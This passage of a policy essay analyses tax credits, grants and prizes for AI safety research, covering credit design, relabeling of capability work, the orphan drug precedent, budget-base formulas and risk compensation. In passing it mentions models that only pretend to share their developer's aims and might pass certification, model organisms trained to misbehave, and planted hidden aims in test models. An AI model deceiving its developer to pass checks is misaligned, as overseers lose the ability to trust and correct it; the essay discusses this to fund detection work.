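Suppose a developer could spend $100 million on a way to detect when an AI model is deceiving its users. The method would bring the developer only $70 million in extra sales and avoided lawsuits, so it drops the project. But three rivals could each have saved $20 million by copying the method, and the lower risk of accidents would have been worth $200 million to the public. Society forgoes $330 million in benefits to save $100 million. A 25% credit would reduce the developer's cost to $75 million, which is still too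 high to justify this project but low enough to justify one that would bring the developer $80 million.

Competition gives a developer another reason to neglect safety work, because a rival may pull ahead in the time it takes. Iskandar Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* cites reports that OpenAI rushed the safety evaluations of its GPT-4o model in 2024 to keep its lead over competitors. An internal analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded the company's limits for harmful persuasion. According to Mills's *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (2026), industry insiders think it may be impossible to reconcile the race with safety.

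Some safety research needs no subsidy, since customers will pay for a chatbot that follows instructions and keeps their data private. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) looked for areas in which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI rarely published and had little commercial reason to work. These included the study of what goes wrong when many AI systems interact, and research on "model organisms," which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study how misbehavior arises. Developers have since published more on model organisms, but a higher credit rate is still easier to justify for these areas than for safety features that sell.

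### What developers spend on safety

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) provides one of the few hard numbers. Safety work took about 6% of the computing that the company used for AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

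*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of the year. If 6% of that went to safety, Anthropic spent about $360 million on computing for safety, or roughly $700 million a year. The safety figure is rough because it applies one week's share to six months and relies on Anthropic's own definition of safety work. It also leaves out salaries, which may be a larger share of the cost of safety research than of training big models.

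OpenAI made a much larger promise in 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to a new safety team. The team received only 1% to 2%, according to *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026), and OpenAI disbanded it in less than a year. The 1% to 2% covers a single team, so it isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 6% for the whole company.

*Racing to Safety*, a 2026 SMU Law Review article by Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel, says AI laboratories invest "tens to hundreds of times more" in making systems powerful than in making them safe. Anthropic's safety share implies a ratio of about 16 to 1, just below that range, if all its other research computing counts as capability research. Anthropic presents itself as putting safety first, so the industry's average ratio is probably higher.

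There is no agreed target for the share of AI research spending that should go to safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan's model starts with a developer that puts 5% of its computing into safety and faces a 75% chance of catastrophe. Moving computing from customers to safety research, especially early on, lowers that chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service.

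These numbers are illustrative, like those in his other papers. But the model gives a good reason to fund safety research early, since what researchers learn now can reduce every later danger.

A 25% credit would probably increase spending much less than this. At the elasticity of 0.3 for large firms, it would raise spending on safety research by 7.5%, which would take Anthropic's share from 6% to about 6.5%. At an elasticity of 1, the share would reach 7.5%. The response could be stronger, because those elasticities describe a company's whole research budget, and a developer may find it easier to move computing between kinds of research than to expand the total.

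### The proposal for a 25% credit

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that published Haykel's article, proposed a 25% credit for safety research in March 2025. It wanted Republicans to include the credit in that year's tax bill, and Axios reported that lawmakers would probably find an incentive more acceptable than new rules. The law Congress passed in July did not include the credit.

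In *AI Security Tax Incentive*, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a credit for developers that spend more on qualifying research than in the previous year, publish their findings, and keep a public safety policy up to date. The Treasury and the IRS would run the credit and could consult expert agencies. It would expire after ten years.

The eight qualifying areas are AI governance, security, safety, alignment (research that tries to make AI systems act on human values), transparency, data privacy, fairness, and collaboration between humans and AI. The list is broad. An interpretability team that studies a model's internal workings would qualify under transparency, but a product team that redesigns a chatbot's screen could claim to be researching human-AI collaboration.

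Haykel illustrates the credit with a hypothetical developer that has $1 billion of income and spends $40 million on qualifying research. He takes 25% of that spending and describes the resulting $10 million as income exempt from tax. At a 21% tax rate, this exemption saves the developer only $2.1 million, or about 5 cents per dollar of research. A true credit would cut its tax bill by the full $10 million. If Congress reduced the credit by the corporate tax rate, as it does with the ordinary research credit, the developer would save $7.9 million.

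The memo calls the incentive a 25% tax credit, so "exemption" may just be loose wording. But Congress would have to choose between the two, because an exemption would be worth slightly less than the 5.5 cents the ordinary credit already pays on an extra dollar.

Some safety work can't earn the ordinary credit. Section 41 excludes routine quality-control testing, management techniques and the social sciences, so standard pre-release tests and much work on AI governance may not qualify. A separate credit could cover this work. It would need a rule against claiming both credits for the same expense, which ARI's memo doesn't mention.

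ARI would add its credit to the existing ones, so capability research would keep its subsidy. Replacing the ordinary credit with a safety credit would end that subsidy. The developer in the earlier example spends a steady $10 billion a year on qualifying research and gets a $550 million credit. If 6% of its research is on safety, a 25% safety credit with the usual reduction would cost about $120 million a year. The replacement would therefore save the government about $430 million a year on this developer.

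### Rewarding buyers and taking credits back

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would combine a safety research credit with incentives for buyers of secure AI products. They would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. They argue that a tax incentive can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable, which matters to politicians who fear losing ground to China.

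Doron Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed a 2025 draft, lists spending that would qualify for the research credit, including alignment research, tests of whether a model can withstand attacks, and staff training in secure design. Under the draft, the categories would start broad and be refined later, because waiting for perfect measures would favor capability research.

The buyers' credit would work like a tax break for an efficient refrigerator. Arbel's example is a business that chooses between two AI services and gets a 10% credit only if it picks the one with a safety certificate. Foreign developers who wanted American customers would also have a reason to earn the certificate. And because the customer claims the credit, it would work even if the developer made no profit.

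But this would cost far more than paying for research. Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026). A 10% credit on all of it would cost $1.6 billion, more than four times what Anthropic seems to have spent on computing for safety research. The actual cost would be lower because some customers are abroad, but the government would still mostly be subsidizing the use of AI.

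Certifying a model would also be harder than certifying a refrigerator, whose electricity use is easy to measure. A certifier would have to judge properties such as whether the model only pretends to share its developer's aims, and a model that pretends well might pass. Arbel suggests starting with simpler requirements and revising them once or twice a year.

The 2025 draft also included escalating tax penalties, according to the abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*. The published article's abstract mentions only recapturing benefits. Narotzki explains that under the draft, a developer could lose past tax benefits if its AI caused a significant safety failure. Recapture limits the penalty to the benefits a developer has received, so one that has never used a credit would have nothing to repay. It also makes funding for public safety research depend on accidents, so researchers working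 to prevent them would get no money from this source if five years passed without one.

### Lessons from the orphan drug credit

Arbel's model for the research credit is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewards companies for developing treatments for rare diseases, normally those affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans. The act gave companies a credit for half the cost of testing such treatments on patients, but Congress cut it to a quarter in 2017. The act also gave companies seven years in which no competitor could sell the same drug for the same disease.

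Companies brought only about ten such drugs to market in the decade before the act. Arbel notes that hundreds have won approval since then. He argues that drug companies already had plenty of money, and that the credit changed where they spent their next dollar. AI developers are also well funded, so he expects a safety credit to work the same way.

Advances in biotechnology would have produced some of this increase anyway. The economist Wesley Yin accounted for this better in *Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2008), which tracked new clinical trials for a large set of rare diseases. He found a significant and lasting increase in trials among the more common of these diseases. The effect on the rarest was much weaker, presumably because even a generous credit can't make up for having almost no customers.

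Yin's result suggests that a tax credit may do little for the safety research that companies neglect most. Insurers may pay a very high price for a rare-disease drug, especially while no competitor can sell it. A method for detecting deception may have no buyers of its own, and rivals can copy it once the developer publishes it. A 25% credit without exclusive rights or a paying market is a much weaker incentive than the one drug companies received.

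Drug companies also stretched the definition of a rare disease. Yin later found that some of the research the act prompted was on rare forms of common diseases. In 2017, Kaiser Health News reported that more than 70 of the roughly 450 drugs with an orphan approval were first sold to the mass market, including the cholesterol drug Crestor and the arthritis drug Humira. Not all of this was waste, because a popular drug may need a new trial to show that it helps patients with a rare disease. But the companies were already earning money from these drugs.

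The clearest case of stretching came in March 2020, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave orphan status to Gilead's remdesivir as a treatment for Covid-19. Fewer than 200,000 Americans had confirmed infections at the time. Within days, after public criticism, Gilead asked the agency to withdraw the status.

All this happened even though the definition relies on counting patients, which is much easier than judging whether research makes AI safer. The orphan drug credit also has a safeguard that AI lacks. A company must get the FDA's approval for orphan status before its testing costs begin to count, so it can't redescribe an old trial on its tax return. It also can't claim the ordinary research credit on the same costs.

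### Deciding what counts as safety research

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known safety technique, is also one of the most profitable. Researchers who worried about AI safety helped develop it. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. OpenAI used the technique to turn a program that only continued text into ChatGPT, which follows instructions. This made the model both better behaved and far more useful, and OpenAI could not have separated the two effects on a tax form.

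Measuring results doesn't solve the problem either. Arbel cites studies showing that scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable, even without any work specifically on safety. Monitoring computer use doesn't solve it because, as Gan notes, a cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or serving users, but has a harder time distinguishing safety research from capability research.

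Congress could pay a reduced rate for research that advances both safety and capabilities, say 10% instead of 25%. That would limit the cost of mistakes, but it would still subsidize some capability research and leave officials to decide which rate applies. A short list of qualifying subjects, such as detecting deception or studying deliberately misbehaving models, would be easier to enforce. But it would go out of date, and researchers with a better idea would get no credit until Congress or an agency added it.

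An expert agency such as CAISI could follow the FDA's example and approve projects before the spending begins. This is probably the most reliable method, but it would require staff who understand the research and developers willing to describe it to them. If each decision took three months, many plans would change before the agency answered. The agency could decide faster by approving whole programs, but it would have less control over what a company did within them.

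A company also has a reason to relabel ordinary research as safety research. After the usual reduction, a 25% safety credit is worth about 20 cents per dollar spent, compared with 5.5 cents for the ordinary credit. A developer that described $1 billion of capability research as safety research would gain more than $140 million. Arbel replies that labs' incentives to invest in capability are already saturated, so elaborate schemes to redirect modest safety subsidies would be "economically irrational." That may be true of diverting money to new capability research, but relabeling changes only how existing research is described, as it did at the Chinese firms mentioned earlier.

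Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would rely on independent attestation and audits, which add costs that are easier for a large company to bear.

ARI's publication rule may deter companies from claiming the credit for capability research disguised as safety research. A company that did this with its best training method would have to reveal the method to its rivals, which would usually cost it more than the credit is worth. Publication also spreads the benefits of real safety research. However, a paper about a weakness can help attackers, so ARI would let companies redact sensitive findings. A company could use this exception to hide the useful part of a capability method, so someone outside the company would have to review the full version.

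### Changing budgets and missing profits

ARI requires spending to exceed the previous year's so that the credit doesn't pay for research that companies already do. But in Haykel's example, a developer that passes this test gets 25% of its whole year's qualifying spending, not just of the increase. A developer that spent $40 million last year would get a credit of about $10 million if it spent $40.1 million this year, and nothing if it spent $39.9 million.

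The rule also rewards erratic budgets. Two hypothetical developers each spend $160 million on safety over four years. One spends $40 million every year, and the other alternates between $20 million and $60 million. Each has followed its own pattern for years. The table shows their total credits at a 25% rate, before any reduction for the corporate tax rate.

| Rule | Steady developer | Alternating developer |
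|---|---|---|
| Must beat last year, credit on all spending | $0 | $30 million |
| Must beat last year, credit on the increase only | $0 | $20 million |
| Credit on spending above half the three-year average | $20 million | $22 million |
| Credit on all spending, with no base | $40 million | $40 million |

Using half of the three-year average as the base, as the ordinary credit does, nearly removes the reward for erratic spending. But extra spending still raises the base for later years, which halves the incentive to do more research from 25 cents on the dollar to 12.5 cents. Paying the credit on all spending, as the orphan drug credit does, keeps the full 25 cents but costs the government twice as much in this example, mostly for research the companies would have done anyway.

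A test against last year's spending is especially unfair to a developer that already spends heavily on safety and has little room to increase it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues make it a general requirement that policy not systematically disadvantage more cautious labs. One way to meet this requirement would be to set the base at a share of each developer's total research spending, say 3%, and give the credit for safety research above that. A developer that spends 6% on safety would then get a credit on half of its safety research every year. The drawback is that companies would gain by making their total research look small, so its definition would be another source of disputes.

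None of these formulas immediately helps a company that owes no tax. Anthropic may be one such company. The Indian Express reports that it had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, down from $2.14 billion a year earlier.

Haykel suggests that such companies could get the credit in cash or sell it. If Anthropic earned a $175 million credit on $700 million of safety computing and sold it to a profitable company for 90 cents on the dollar, Anthropic would get $157.5 million and the buyer would keep $17.5 million. A cash payment avoids that loss, but it attracts companies that exist mainly to make claims. The IRS would have to either check those claims before paying, which is slow, or try to recover the money afterward from companies that may have spent it.

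### When safer models lead to faster development

Better safety research can also lead a developer to take more risks. Suppose each new model carries a 2% chance of a serious accident, and the developer releases one a year. New safeguards cut the risk of each release to 1%. If the developer feels confident enough to release three models a year, the yearly risk rises to about 3%. The safeguards would reduce the yearly risk only if the developer released fewer than two models a year.

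Congress could deny the credit to developers whose safety frameworks don't commit them to stop when tests show a dangerous ability. ARI's proposal moves in this direction by requiring developers to state publicly what they will do when their models cross certain thresholds. However, a careful developer might delay a useful model because of a badly chosen test, and a careless one could choose thresholds it never expects to reach. It would also help to pay more for research that reveals danger than for safeguards on a finished product, since evidence of danger gives a developer a reason to slow down. But users would wait longer for protection against known dangers.

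A safety credit can also speed up development by giving developers money to spend on other work. At an elasticity of 0.3, a 25% credit would lead a developer that spends $700 million on safety to spend about $50 million more, and the government would pay it nearly $190 million. The developer could use the other $140 million for anything, including capability research.

This could matter even if the money goes to a relatively careful company. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen et al., 2023) models competing developers that can differ in how safety-conscious they are. In the model, subsidizing a developer often makes AI safer if it is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but can do harm if it is only somewhat more so. The model doesn't show that a credit for safety research alone would do harm, but it is a reason to avoid large payments for research that developers were going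 to do anyway. Paying only for spending above a base reduces those payments, but it creates the budget problems just described.

Fist and colleagues propose that the government set a threshold in advance for when AI's automation of its own research becomes dangerous. If AI crossed it, companies would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or helps people make better use of existing AI. A safety credit alone rewards only added safety research, so a company can claim it while expanding the dangerous work just as fast. Rewarding a shift in resources would address this, but officials would have to identify risky research as well as safe research.

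### Grants and prizes

The government can also fund projects directly through grants. It then chooses the research itself, rather than learning afterward what companies chose, as it does with a tax credit. This lets it support work that no company expects to profit from. It can also fund universities that owe no tax, and require grant recipients to publish their results.

Governments have begun to fund safety research. Several have founded safety institutes that both carry out research and fund it elsewhere, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). *Math for AI safety* (2026), a guide for mathematicians who want to enter the field, lists Britain's AI Security Institute as a funder alongside private grantmakers. In July 2025, the institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research, with £15 million (about $20 million).

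The $430 million a year that Congress could save on one large developer would pay for more than 20 funds of that size. But spending that much well would be hard. A funder has to invite proposals, send them to experts for review, and sign agreements, while a company can start work as soon as it knows its costs will qualify. Much of the best research may also need access to unreleased models and more computing than a university can afford. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* advises funders to consider which institutions suit which work, and cites academic research on models' internal workings as one good fit.

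The supply of researchers limits both approaches, and a generous credit may mainly raise their pay. A grant program can pay to train more of them. *Math for AI safety* mentions two programs, MATS and SPAR, that pair newcomers with mentors for a first research project. But training won't produce experienced researchers in time for next year's models.

Grants have other weaknesses. Officials can back fashionable ideas or reward applicants for writing well, and Congress may cut the budget in any year, whereas a tax credit continues until it expires or Congress changes it. A funder can also support research that turns out to make AI more dangerous, but it can examine that risk project by project, which the IRS can't.

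With a prize, the government pays only for a result, so it doesn't have to choose projects in advance or decide whether a laboratory's spending counts as safety research. For example, one team could train hidden aims into a set of test models, and the government could offer $50 million for a method that reliably finds those aims without the team's help. If a laboratory thinks it has a 10% chance of winning, it should be willing to spend up to $5 million on the attempt.

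But a prize pays only at the end, so small laboratories would need investors or an advance. Several teams may also duplicate each other's work, and the winning method may find aims that people planted in test models but miss those that arise by accident. Prizes suit problems that researchers can state precisely, and they can't yet do that for much of AI safety.

Arbel also suggests a presidential medal, with no prize money, for breakthroughs in AI safety. He cites an estimate that the Baldrige award for quality management brought benefits 820 times its cost, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the award, commissioned that estimate. He also notes that workplaces in a federal recognition program have injury rates about half their industry's average, but the program admits only workplaces that already have low rates. A medal would cost very little, so it could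 be worth trying on weaker evidence than a tax credit would need, but it wouldn't pay for any chips or researchers.
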